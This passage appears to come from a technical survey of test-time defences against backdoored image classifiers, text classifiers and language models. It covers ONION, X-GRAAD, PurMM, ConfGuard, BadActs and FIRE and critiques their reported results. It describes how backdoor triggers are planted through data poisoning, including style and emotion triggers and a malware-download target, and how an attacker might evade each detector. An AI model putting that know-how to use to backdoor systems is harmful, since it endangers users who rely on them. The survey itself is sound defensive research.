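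Each cell for CIFAR-10 gives the attack success rate, then the percentage of triggered images that received their true label.

| Trigger | BDMAE | ZIP | SampDetox | SemPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.7 / 86.2 | 0.9 / 82.1 | 1.0 / 76.1 | 0.9 / 86.2 |
| Faint noise over the image | 30.5 / 30.1 | 1.6 / 58.1 | 0.7 / 69.2 | 1.2 / 82.8 |
| Faint cartoon over the image | 97.0 / 2.8 | 1.2 / 75.8 | 1.2 / 72.8 | 2.4 / 83.2 |
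| Warping | 57.3 / 32.6 | 9.1 / 55.8 | 0.5 / 74.3 | 1.4 / 82.1 |

BDMAE handled the patch trigger well but did almost nothing against the cartoon trigger. Sun and colleagues had said that BDMAE focuses on local triggers, and suggested transforming the whole image first when the trigger covers all of it. ZIP blocked most of the attacks that BDMAE missed, but often didn't restore the right answer. It also reduced average clean accuracy from 89.4% to 75.7%, while BDMAE reduced it to 88.3%.

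As expected, the smooth cartoon trigger succeeded against ZIP more often than the noise trigger on two other datasets, even though Yu and colleagues had made the cartoon fainter. With ZIP running, the noise trigger succeeded 3.4% of the time on traffic signs and the cartoon 11.6%. On Imagenette, the rates were 4.6% and 15.8%.

A defense that works on one dataset can fail on another. SampDetox almost eliminated the noise attack on CIFAR-10, but the same attack still succeeded 98% of the time on the larger photographs in Imagenette.

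Yu and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method and seem to have counted different images for different defences. With no defence on CIFAR-10, they report that 100% of triggered images received the target class and 10% received their true label. Both figures can be correct only if the second includes images that already belonged to the target class. For BDMAE against the cartoon trigger, the two figures add up to 99.8%, which suggests that those images were left out. Differences of a few percentage points therefore mean little, but BDMAE's failures are far too large to be explained by this inconsistency.

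### When fine detail determines the class

Small changes to an image matter more on a speed-limit sign, where a few pixels separate one number from another, than in a photograph of a horse. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ZIP lowered accuracy on clean images by about 5 percentage points on Imagenette, 14 on CIFAR-10 and 17 on traffic signs. SampDetox lowered it by less than 1 point on Imagenette and 11 on CIFAR-10, but by 46 on traffic signs, from 98% to 52%.

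Image size explains part of this, because Imagenette photographs are 256 pixels wide and the other images are only 32. But it can't explain why SampDetox did four times as much damage to the traffic signs as to the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are the same size.

Sun and colleagues tried DiffPure, a diffusion-based method for removing adversarial changes, and found that it altered people's expressions and facial features and sometimes failed to restore the digits on traffic signs. The results looked like plausible photographs, but face recognition requires the face to stay the same.

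SemPurify uses a description of the image to try to preserve such details. On Imagenette, a model with a patch backdoor had 69% clean accuracy when only the word tags guided the restoration and 83% when only the embedding did. Words like "church" and "tower" evidently leave out much of what the classifier uses. Even with both, SemPurify lost about 7 points of accuracy on clean traffic signs.

### Detecting and Repairing changes the model

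In *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, Guan, Liang and He (2023) also work with incoming queries, but they repair the model instead of purifying the image. They collect a batch of 100 unlabelled images, some with triggers, and use them to find and permanently prune the units responsible for the backdoor.

The method detects triggered images by testing each image in a batch in turn. It temporarily prunes the units that the image activates strongly but that matter little to the batch as a whole, then counts how many predictions in the batch change. If the image carries a trigger, the pruning tends to disable the backdoor, so predictions for the other triggered images change too.

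The method then estimates each unit's Shapley value, a game-theory measure of a player's average contribution to a team, treating the units as players. It prunes units that contribute a lot to the attack and little to ordinary predictions, using the model's original answers in place of true labels. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, average attack success fell from 88% to 2.3%, and accuracy from 92.3% to 89.7%.

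The method needs triggered queries to learn from. When only 1% of queries carry a trigger, Guan and colleagues combine 20 batches, or 2,000 images, which would contain about 20 triggered images. In the earlier example of a service with 100 triggered queries in a million, 2,000 images would contain 0.2 triggered images on average. The attacker could probably finish before the defender had collected enough examples.

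### BackdoorIDS: masking until the embedding jumps

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one test to look for both kinds of trigger. The test is for encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding for other models to use. While a trigger is active, it largely determines the embedding, so masking other parts of the image has little effect. Once masking damages the trigger enough, the backdoor switches off and the embedding jumps to reflect the image's real content. A clean image's embedding should change more gradually.

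BackdoorIDS divides the image into 256 patches and hides them one by one in random order. It stops after three-quarters of the sequence, because even clean embeddings shift sharply when almost nothing is visible. It computes an embedding at each step and takes the average cosine distance $\tilde{P}$ between the first five, which measures how much they differ in direction. The clustering radius is then

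$$r = s\tilde{P},$$

where $s$ is 5 for small encoders and 50 for large pretrained ones. A standard algorithm, DBSCAN, groups embeddings that are connected through dense neighbourhoods of this radius. BackdoorIDS flags the image if it finds more than one group.

If the first five embeddings of a triggered image differ by only 0.001 on average, then with $s = 50$ the radius is 0.05, and a later jump of 0.6 splits the sequence into two groups. If the first five embeddings of a clean image differ by 0.01, the radius is 0.5, and the embeddings stay in one group because the steps between them are small. The defender needs no reference data because the radius is computed from the image's own embeddings.

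Across five attacked encoders, BackdoorIDS detected between 83% and 97% of triggered images, with the highest rate against a trigger spread over the whole image. But it flagged between 17% and 28% of clean images, which would mean at least 170,000 false alarms for the service with a million queries. On one encoder, a coarser grid of 64 patches reduced false positives from 26% to 7% but also lowered detection from 96% to 86%.

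BackdoorIDS rejects the images it flags instead of repairing them, so even a correctly detected image gets no prediction. To compare it with ZIP and SampDetox, Huang and colleagues counted every clean image it flagged as an error. Attack success was 3% to 8% with BackdoorIDS, 16% to 82% with ZIP and 11% to 47% with SampDetox. In one test, BackdoorIDS rejected 17% of clean images but still had higher clean accuracy than ZIP, at 65.7% against 62.2%, so ZIP's repairs lowered clean accuracy more than those rejections did.

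The tests also included noisy and compressed images. Detection failed on one large encoder under strong JPEG compression. An attacker who knew about the method might instead train a trigger that weakens gradually as patches disappear, which would remove the jump.

### How long a repair takes

Guan and colleagues argue for changing the model partly because treating every image separately slows prediction. Yu and colleagues measured the delay on one A100 graphics processor, using 50 images of 256 × 256 pixels. Their tests included DataElixir, which combines a detector with diffusion-based repair. The figures in the last column are based on the assumption that the processor handles the images one at a time.

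| Defence | Seconds per image | Time for 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink and pad | 0.005 | 1.3 hours |
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 2.4 days |
| SemPurify | 0.51 | 5.9 days |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 12 days |
| SampDetox | 12.2 | 141 days |
| DataElixir | 15.3 | 177 days |

A car at 50 km/h would cover about 3 metres while BDMAE repaired an image, 15 metres with ZIP and 170 metres with SampDetox. The objection is therefore strong against the slowest methods in a car, but weak against BDMAE in a photo-sorting service. A customer of a hosted model would also pay for BDMAE's 47 predictions, which could matter more than the computing time.

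Detection can be faster. BackdoorIDS took 0.03 seconds for small images and about 0.2 seconds for larger ones on an RTX 4090. With LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, it took 3.2 seconds, compared with the 9.9 seconds the model took to respond.

Repairing only flagged images would also save time. If a detector flagged about 10,000 of the million queries, SampDetox would need 1.4 days instead of 141. But any trigger the detector missed would reach the model unrepaired. Yu and colleagues attribute DataElixir's mixed results on traffic signs to such misses. It preserved 95% clean accuracy, but only 34% of triggered signs received their true label.

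## Triggers in text and visual tokens

A defender can blur a whole photograph slightly and leave it recognisable, but changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning. Defences for text therefore usually look for the few words that carry the trigger.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector. At every layer, it updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much each one contributes. Each token's weights over all the tokens sum to 1. Each layer has several units called heads, which calculate separate sets of weights in parallel. Models that also read images turn small regions of the image into visual tokens and process them alongside the text tokens.

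Most defences at this level assume that a few tokens dominate the computation when the backdoor is active. This is plausible if the trigger is a rare word. A model that has learned to classify every film review containing "tq" as negative will do so regardless of the rest of the text.

### Deleting words that don't fit

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, search the text for a trigger without examining the model under attack. They use a separate language model, GPT-2, to compute the text's perplexity, which measures how unexpected its words are. If GPT-2 gives word $w_i$ the probability $P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$ after reading the words before it, the perplexity of $m$ words is

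$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/m}.$$

Fluent text has low perplexity. ONION gives each word $i$ a suspicion score $f_i = p_0 - p_i$, where $p_0$ is the perplexity of the full text and $p_i$ is its perplexity without that word. It deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model.

If GPT-2 gives each of the ten words in the review "The plot drags and the actress is out of place" a probability of 1 in 50, the review's perplexity is 50. If an attacker then inserts "tq" before "out", and GPT-2 gives it a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to 123. Removing "tq" lowers the perplexity by 73, so ONION gives it a score of 73 and deletes it.

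The trigger can also be a phrase, such as "as my sister says", inserted after "and". If its words are as predictable as the rest of the review, the perplexity stays at 50. ONION tests one word at a time, and deleting "sister" leaves "as my says". If "says" now has a probability of 1 in 5,000, the perplexity rises to 71 and "sister" gets a score of −21. Deleting any one word of the phrase makes the review less fluent, so ONION keeps all four.

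A writing style is even harder to remove this way. In "And lo, the plot did drag, and the actress was as one lost", ONION might delete "lo", but the rest would still be in a biblical style.

In a longer review of 150 ordinary words, the same "tq" would raise the perplexity by only 3.4, so a threshold that works for short reviews can miss it.

Qi and colleagues reported that ONION protected BERT and an older type of network against five attacks. It was less effective against later attacks. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) used triggers that preserved a sentence's syntactic structure, and ONION missed far more of them than it caught. In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ONION against triggers that consisted of a sentence structure or of a biblical, Shakespearean or poetic style, and it detected between 0.8% and 20% of the triggered inputs.

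### X-GRAAD: scoring tokens inside the model

In *Unmasking Backdoors*, Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2026) look for the trigger in the model's computation. Their defence, X-GRAAD, needs access to the model's weights and a set of clean examples. It gives high scores only to tokens that both receive a lot of attention and strongly influence the prediction.

To measure attention, X-GRAAD averages the weights over all heads and layers. Let $\bar{a}_{k',k}$ be the average weight that token $k'$ gives to token $k$. Each token's weights sum to 1, so $n$ tokens receive a total of $n$, or 1 on average. The attention score is what a token receives minus that average:

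$$A_k = \sum_{k'=1}^{n} \bar{a}_{k',k} - 1.$$

To measure influence, X-GRAAD computes the gradient of the model's raw output $\ell$ for the predicted class with respect to the token's input vector $e_k$. The gradient score $G_k$ is the length of this gradient, $\lVert \partial \ell / \partial e_k \rVert_2$, divided by the average length for the text. The anomaly score of the whole text is the highest product:

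$$\psi(x) = \max_k A_k G_k.$$

For a four-token review, the calculation might look like this.

| Token | Attention received | $A_k$ | Gradient length | $G_k$ | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| film | 0.8 | −0.2 | 2 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| tq | 1.9 | 0.9 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.40 |
| drags | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.13 |

The review's anomaly score is 2.40. A comma that received as much attention as "tq" but barely affected the prediction would score close to zero.

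For BERT, Das and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on clean validation texts, so X-GRAAD flags about 5% of clean inputs. For ALBERT, a compact model that reuses one attention block at every layer, they use the 65th percentile, which flags about 35%. They justify this as roughly one standard deviation above the mean, but in a normal distribution that point is the 84th percentile and would flag only 16%. They also explain that ALBERT needs a lower threshold to separate clean from triggered texts, but a defender without triggered examples couldn't have known that.

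In a flagged text, X-GRAAD randomly inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious token or tokens. "tq" might become "txq", which no longer matches the trigger. The model then classifies the altered text.

### How well X-GRAAD worked

Das and colleagues tested three attacks: BadNets, which here inserts rare words; RIPPLES; and LWS, which learns word substitutions. SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, for which the attacks' target class is "negative", and AG's News has four topics. The table gives the range of attack success rates over the three attacks with X-GRAAD running, and the range of clean accuracy over all nine tests of each model.

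| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | AG's News | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.7–95.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0–2.7% | 0.2–9.0% | 0–0.3% | 88.4–94.3% |
| ALBERT | 0.2–20.1% | 0.1–6.0% | 0–0.4% | 81.5–94.3% |
| RoBERTa | 0–1.8% | 0.5–1.5% | 0.7–26.9% | 88.5–95.5% |
| DeBERTa | 10.8–22.4% | 8.6–26.2% | 2.1–48.5% | 92.7–94.3% |

The zero attack success rates for BERT are surprising, because ordinary mistakes can count as successful attacks, as in the VFLIP tests, and a model with 91% to 93% clean accuracy should misclassify a few positive reviews. A separate test on SST-2, in which the poisoned training examples kept their correct labels, suggests that the model may have answered "positive" too often. With X-GRAAD, attack success was 1.2% and the model classified 91.0% of all triggered reviews correctly. If half the reviews were positive, it got 98.8% of those right but only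 about 83% of the negative ones.

X-GRAAD also reduced attack success on BERT for the short trigger phrases "the silver quill", "a crimson echo" and "james bond", to between 1.2% and 5.8%, compared with 13.5% to 31.7% for ONION. The model had come to depend mainly on one word of each phrase, such as "bond", so altering that word was enough.

The assumption held less well for DeBERTa. On AG's News, BadNets attacks still succeeded 48.5% of the time against X-GRAAD, compared with 3.9% against ONION. The trigger was evidently unusual enough to detect with GPT-2, even though DeBERTa's attention and gradients didn't reveal it.

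With ONION running on SST-2, BadNets succeeded 14% of the time against BERT but 100% of the time against RoBERTa. ONION edits the text without using the classifier, so the two results should be similar. The difference may come from how the tests were set up, and it makes small gaps between the defences hard to interpret.

### PurMM: blanking out parts of an image

In *PurMM*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) use attention to protect models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned two such models, LLaVA and InternVL, on data in which 10% of the images had a small black square in the centre and were always paired with the answer "I can't answer your question!" In the early layers of the resulting models, attention looked similar with and without the square, but in the deeper layers it concentrated on the square.

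PurMM runs the query once to obtain the attention weights. At each layer, it averages the attention that each visual token receives, clusters the tokens by these averages, and marks the cluster with the highest mean. It then combines the marked tokens from all layers.

This usually marks too much of the image, because early layers also focus on ordinary content. PurMM therefore keeps a token marked only if it lies within the 3 × 3 neighbourhood of a token marked by the deeper half of the model. It then sets the embeddings of the tokens that are still marked to zero and runs the query again.

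PurMM has no step for deciding that an image is clean. It removes some tokens from every image, because some cluster always has the highest mean. The filter can't unmark a token that a deep layer marked, because each token belongs to its own neighbourhood. If a user asks what a dog is doing, the deep layers may well concentrate on the dog, and PurMM would then remove tokens that show it.

The damage to clean images was nevertheless small for LLaVA. For Flickr30k, the clean and recovery columns show caption-similarity scores instead of percentages.

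| Dataset | Clean performance | Attack success | Correct answers on triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 87.3 → 84.6 | 99.6% → 0.8% | 0.4 → 83.9 |
| IconQA | 82.3 → 80.1 | 84.4% → 4.0% | 11.1 → 72.6 |
| Flickr30k | 71.2 → 66.2 | 83.0% → 5.4% | 11.2 → 65.4 |

On ScienceQA, LLaVA with PurMM was almost as accurate on triggered images as on clean ones. Of the pixel repairs from the previous section, ZIP recovered only 23.2% of the correct answers and SampDetox only 6.8%. PurMM recovered 75.8% without its deep-layer filter, so preserving ordinary content helped.

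Part of the reason is that these questions rarely depend on every part of the image. When Jiang and colleagues zeroed a random 20% of the visual tokens, LLaVA's clean accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points on ScienceQA and 0.4 on IconQA. Zeroing would probably do more harm if PurMM removed the one small number in a chart that the answer depended on.

InternVL was harder to protect. Attacks still succeeded 8.5% of the time on ScienceQA, 31.5% on IconQA and 27.3% on Flickr30k, and clean accuracy on ScienceQA fell by 7.6 points.

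Jiang and colleagues also tried to defeat PurMM by placing two or three squares in an image, which should divide the model's attention. LLaVA still answered 82% to 83% of triggered ScienceQA questions correctly. Their conclusion that an attacker can't evade PurMM by dispersing attention is too broad, because each square was still a conspicuous local trigger. A harder test would use a backdoor trained to keep the attention on its trigger within the normal range.

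### When the flagged token carries meaning

ONION, X-GRAAD and PurMM remove a suspect token's content without trying to restore the original. This loses almost no meaning when the token is "tq". But X-GRAAD could easily flag "not" in the clean review "The film is not good", because a sentiment classifier should attend to that word and rely on it, and the effect would then depend on which repair is used.

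| Repair | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Delete the token, as ONION does | The film is good |
| Alter its characters, as X-GRAAD does | The film is nxot good |
| Set its vector to zero, as PurMM does for images | The film is [blank] good |
| Predict it from the context | The film is very good |

Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Altering its characters is less disruptive because the model may recognise the misspelled word, but a random change could also produce "now" or "hot". Zeroing the token preserves only its position.

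Reconstruction isn't clearly better in this case. A language model filling the gap from context could easily choose "very", and the false sentence would look normal. Like the insurer's rebuilt activity values, the replacement reflects what is typical, and the typical word is wrong here.

Reconstruction works better than zeroing when a black square covers a patch of sky, because a masked autoencoder can fill in the sky convincingly, while zeroing leaves a hole in the image. If a trigger replaces "actress" in a review with an odd synonym, the rest of the text may be enough to recover the original word.

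### ConfGuard: watching for steady confidence

When a model writes free-form text, the defender can also look for the backdoor in the output. The model generates text one token at a time and assigns each token a probability. A backdoor that always produces the same sentence needs many training examples containing that sentence. With 10,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned, and three passes over the data, the model trains on the attacker's sentence 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times. Wang and colleagues found that the model then reproduces the sentence with a probability close to 1 for every token, which they call "sequence lock".

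ConfGuard flags a query and stops the output if more than ten consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99.

A clean answer usually contains points where several continuations are reasonable. If each token independently had a 70% chance of being assigned a probability above 0.99, all eleven tokens in a given run would exceed that threshold only 2% of the time. If the chance were 90%, they would do so 31% of the time, so predictable text can cause false alarms.

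Wang and colleagues tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with a rare word, a sentence structure and three writing styles as triggers. In the main tests, the attacker's target was a command to download and run malicious software. Average detection rates for each model and dataset ranged from 94.1% to 99.8%, and average false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.6%. The highest average false positive rate was for Qwen on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and one test there with a different target reached 60%. The researchers suspect that Qwen had already trained on similar questions. All the answers also began with "The answer is", which may have contributed.

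ConfGuard works with hosted models because it needs only the probability of each generated token. It requires no clean data and added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds, whereas ONION doubled the response time. But ConfGuard doesn't repair anything, so the user gets no answer to the original question. By the time it raises an alarm, the model has produced eleven tokens of the attacker's text. An operator would have to hold back the output until the check was complete, especially if another program executes it.

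A short target, such as the refusal of about seven tokens that Jiang and colleagues used, can escape the check. An attacker could also train the model to express the same message in different words each time. Wang and colleagues mention a trigger that makes a model disparage a politician, but they tested only three fixed target strings. Detection also depends on the poisoning rate. On CommonsenseQA, it was poor at low rates and approached 100% only at about 15%.

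### Emotional style as a trigger

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used an emotional tone, such as anger, as the trigger instead of a single word. They rewrote about 1% of the fine-tuning instructions in that tone, keeping the underlying request but varying the wording between examples. Without a defence, the attack succeeded at least 98.25% of the time on four language models.

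ONION made almost no difference to the attack, which still succeeded 98.25% to 100% of the time on AG's News. At its chosen threshold, ONION flagged 3.5% to 5.8% of emotional inputs, about the same as its false positive rate on clean ones. By contrast, it reduced the success rate of a trigger consisting of the words "instantly" and "frankly" from 96.7% to 25.75% on Llama 2.

Capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji explain only part of the effect. Adding all three to neutral instructions activated the backdoor 45.3% of the time on average, but removing them from emotional instructions reduced attack success only from 98.4% to 93.1%. X-GRAAD alters a few characters in the most suspicious tokens, so it would probably work poorly here, although Liu and colleagues didn't test it.

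Rewriting emotional instructions in a neutral tone reduced attack success to 0% for all four types of emotion, and the model performed about as well as on the original instructions. This test was meant to show what activated the backdoor, but it also suggests a defence in which another language model rewrites every query neutrally before it reaches the suspect model. The defender would have to guess that tone was the trigger. For film reviews, the rewriting would also remove some of the evidence that the classifier needs.

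ConfGuard might catch this attack in free-form generation, because the model responded to every emotional instruction with the same long sentence. That sentence appeared 1,456 times during training, once in each of 364 poisoned examples over four passes. In classification, where the output is a short label such as "Sports", ConfGuard would have no long sequence to detect.

Liu and colleagues found one successful prediction-time defence, CleanGen. It compares the suspect model's token probabilities with those of a clean reference model and replaces tokens to which the suspect model assigns a much higher probability. Attack success fell to 0%, with almost no change in performance on clean instructions. But the defender needs a trusted model trained for the same task, and someone who has one may not need the suspect model. A poorly matched reference also causes false alarms. When Wang and colleagues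 used CleanGen as a detector on CommonsenseQA, it flagged 54% of clean inputs.

Emotional inputs also formed separate clusters in the model's hidden layers. This might help defences such as DAN, which scores distances between representations, or BadActs, which repairs activations. But a genuinely angry customer would probably shift the representations in much the same way as an attacker.

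## Triggers that shift internal activations

ONION fails against a trigger based on biblical style because no single word is the trigger. But any trigger that changes the prediction must also change activations inside the model. Positive and negative reviews also produce different activations, so a defence must look for a more specific change. It can assume that the trigger pushes some units, or neurons, outside their range on clean inputs, or that it shifts the activations of different inputs in roughly the same direction.

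BadActs relies on the normal activation ranges of individual units, and FIRE relies on a common direction. Both need access to the activations, so a customer of a hosted model can't use either.

### BadActs: a normal range for every unit

Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, protect text classifiers by monitoring the outputs of every layer. In BERT, with 12 layers of 768 units, that makes 9,216 activations. From clean validation texts, they estimate the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each activation $r_i$. NAS, their detection score, is the share of the $n$ units that stay within three standard deviations of the mean:

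$$\text{NAS}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,|r_i-\mu_i| \leq 3\sigma_i\,\right].$$

With this score, unlike most anomaly scores, a low value is suspicious. If the activations are normally distributed, about 25 of the 9,216 fall outside their ranges on a typical clean text.

BadActs flags a text if its score is below the 20th percentile of the clean scores. It therefore flags about 20% of clean texts, or roughly 200,000 in the earlier example of a million queries. Yi and colleagues accept this because they repair flagged texts instead of rejecting them.

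The repair uses a separate set of intervals. BadActs raises any activation below its interval to the lower limit, and reduces any activation above it to the upper limit. To find the narrowest intervals that preserve normal behaviour, it starts with very wide ones and uses gradient descent to minimise

$$\frac{1}{|X||Y|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{c \in Y}\left(\bar{g}_c(x)-g_c(x)\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{l}\lVert z_l^{\text{up}}-z_l^{\text{low}}\rVert_2.$$

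Here $X$ is the clean validation set, $Y$ is the set of classes, $g_c(x)$ is the model's raw output for class $c$, and $\bar{g}_c(x)$ is the same output with clipping. The vectors $z_l^{\text{low}}$ and $z_l^{\text{up}}$ are the lower and upper limits for layer $l$. The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on clean texts, and the second penalises wide intervals. Yi and colleagues give 3% as an example of an acceptable loss of validation accuracy.

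MM-BD had already clipped activations to weaken backdoors, and *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (2023) had proposed clipping for both repair and detection.

### A three-unit example

Suppose a sentiment classifier has three units and predicts "positive" when their activations add up to more than 1. An attacker adds a trigger to a negative review.

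| Unit | Clean mean and standard deviation | Range for scoring | Interval for clipping | Without trigger | With trigger | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 1 | −3 to 3 | −1.8 to 1.8 | −2 | −2 | −1.8 |
| 2 | 2 and 0.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1.6 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 3 | −1 and 1 | −4 to 2 | −2 to 0 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | | −1.9 | 5.5 | 0.7 |

Only unit 2 leaves its scoring range, so the review's NAS falls from 1 to 0.67. If this score is below the threshold, BadActs clips all three activations. The total then drops to 0.7, and the model correctly predicts "negative".

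The clipped activations still differ from the originals. Clipping moves unit 2 only to the edge of its interval, not back to 1.6, and it also changes unit 1, which the trigger never affected. The prediction is right only because unit 1 strongly indicates a negative review. If its activation had been −0.5, the total would have been −0.4 without the trigger but 2.0 after clipping, and the attack would have succeeded.

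### Results in 2024

Yi and colleagues tested BERT on SST-2, Yelp reviews, AG's News and HSOL, a dataset for identifying toxic language. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", the sentence "I watch this 3D movie", a biblical style and a fixed sentence structure. The table shows averages over the four datasets, in percent. The last column is the accuracy of a model without a backdoor on the same triggered texts.

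| Trigger | Attack success with ONION | Attack success with BadActs | Recovery rate with BadActs | Accuracy of a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 25.8 | 9.9 | 88.7 | 93.9 |
| Sentence | 87.0 | 15.5 | 82.5 | 90.7 |
| Biblical style | 91.5 | 35.7 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| Sentence structure | 96.2 | 34.6 | 61.5 | 76.1 |

(For sentence structure on SST-2, the published results give 51.21% for both attack success and recovery, which can't be right with two classes. The average here uses 48.79% for attack success, which matches the published overall average.)

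BadActs did far better than ONION against style and structure triggers, but those attacks still succeeded about a third of the time. Some of the missing accuracy is due to the rewritten texts themselves, many of which even a clean model misclassified. Yi and colleagues suggest that the rewriting sometimes distorts the true label.

Average clean accuracy was 93.1% with the defense, compared with about 93.5% for the undefended models. The loss was small largely because the detector selected which texts to clip. Clipping every text reduced clean accuracy to 90.7% and raised the recovery rate only from 73.7% to 75.3%.

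Yi and colleagues describe the clean data requirement as small. Their validation sets ranged from about 1,000 texts for SST-2 to 12,000 for AG's News.

### Later tests of BadActs

Hu and colleagues (2025) retested BadActs, and *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a method that retrains the model. Both papers, like the original BadActs paper, used BERT and poisoned 20% of the training data. The three papers reported the following attack success rates on SST-2 with BadActs running:

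| Trigger | Yi and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 18.9% | 37.8% | 18.4% |
| Sentence | 31.3% | 53.9% | 50.6% |
| Biblical style | 57.7% | 45.6% | 56.8% |
| Sentence structure | 48.8% | 42.1% | 82.3% |

The disagreement was much larger on AG's News, where the average over the four triggers was 8% in the original tests and 71% in Zhang and colleagues'. In their test of the rare-word trigger, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time with BadActs and 83.6% without it. Clipping could in principle cause this increase, but a problem with the setup seems at least as likely. Still, none of the three sets of results supports relying on BadActs against style or structure triggers.

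The detector also did worse in Hu and colleagues' tests, partly because they aimed for 5% false positives instead of 20%. But its AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, was lower too. For sentence-structure triggers on SST-2, it was 0.73, compared with 0.89 in the original paper.

Yi and colleagues tested BadActs against an adaptive attack that trains the model to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. On SST-2, the recovery rate fell from 81% to 75% for rare-word triggers and from 57% to 44% for sentence-structure triggers. With two classes, 44% is worse than random guessing, though they call BadActs resistant because performance "only drops moderately". They found that some units remained far from their clean ranges despite the training.

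The figures without the adaptive attack match those for BadActs without its detector, so this test seems to have clipped activations for every text. It therefore doesn't show whether such an attack would evade the detector, though evasion is probably the main reason to train a model this way.

### FIRE: subtracting a common shift

In *Kill it with FIRE*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) repair an image classifier's activations by estimating how the trigger shifts them and subtracting that shift. They first used known triggers to test whether the shift is similar across images. They averaged the difference between activations with and without the trigger over 100 images, then subtracted this average from the activations of other triggered images. They repeated the test at five depths in the network. The table shows the percentage of triggered CIFAR-10 images that received their true label.

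| Attack | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended (a faint image over the photograph) | 93.0 | 90.2 | 78.8 | 67.6 | 50.6 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 13.3 | 7.3 | 89.7 | 87.4 | 60.0 |
| InputAware (a different trigger for each image) | 2.7 | 4.2 | 8.8 | 22.4 | 88.1 |

Compared with clean accuracy of 91% to 94%, subtraction worked very well or badly depending on the depth at which it was applied. A faint image used as a trigger produces a consistent shift in the earliest layer, while InputAware's varying triggers produce a common shift only near the end of the network. In 10 of 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, subtraction at the best depth brought accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy.

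A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to estimate the shift from incoming queries. FIRE assumes that a separate detector has already flagged the images it receives. At each depth $\ell$, it keeps three averages: $\mu_\ell^{\text{clean}}$ for a set of clean images, $\mu_\ell^{\text{flag}}$ for the images flagged so far, and $\mu_\ell^{\text{aug}}$ for copies of the flagged images with blurring and altered colours. The estimated shift is

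$$\hat{b}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{flag}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{clean}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_\ell^{\text{flag}}-\mu_\ell^{\text{aug}}\right).$$

The second difference depends on blurring to damage the trigger more than the image's real content. FIRE updates the estimate with each flagged image, then subtracts the estimate at the shallowest depth and runs the remaining layers. If the prediction changes, FIRE returns the new one. Otherwise it tries the next depth, and if no depth changes the prediction, it keeps the original.

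Using both differences helps because each has a weakness. With only one flagged image, the difference from the clean average is that image minus the average. Subtracting all of it would leave only the average, whatever the image was, so the prediction would no longer depend on the image. Comparing the image with blurred copies avoids this problem but reveals only the part of the trigger that blurring removes.

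Using the difference from the clean average would also be a problem in a two-class task. If the target class is "positive", every triggered review useful to the attacker is really negative, while the clean average lies between the two classes. Subtracting the full difference would move the triggered reviews, on average, to that in-between point instead of back among the negative ones. This matters less for the datasets in these tests, which have 10 and 43 classes.

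### How well FIRE worked

Ahlers and colleagues compared FIRE with the diffusion-based repair ZIP and with shrinking and padding the image. These are recovery rates in percent, averaged over seven attacks.

| Dataset and network | ZIP | Shrink and pad | FIRE, first flagged image | FIRE, tenth flagged image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 38.7 | 58.7 | 21.8 | 72.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 34 layers | 37.4 | 57.6 | 23.2 | 72.1 |
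| Traffic signs, 18 layers | 40.6 | 40.7 | 55.6 | 65.9 |

By the tenth image, FIRE did better than ZIP in all 21 tests. However, ZIP recovered only 27% of CIFAR-10 images with a small patch in these tests, compared with 82% in the SemPurify tests, so FIRE's lead may partly reflect a poor baseline. FIRE also did better than shrinking and padding, a stronger baseline, in 19 of the 21 tests.

FIRE needs about ten attacks before it works this well, which helps an attacker who needs only one or two successes, such as someone putting a sticker on a single stop sign. For the first image on CIFAR-10, shrinking and padding would be a much better choice than FIRE.

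FIRE took 11 to 27 milliseconds per image on an A100 graphics processor, after a setup of about a quarter of a second. A car at 50 km/h would travel less than half a metre during the repair. ZIP took about 1.4 to 1.5 seconds. FIRE also needs few clean images. The tests used 100, but about ten were enough for most attacks.

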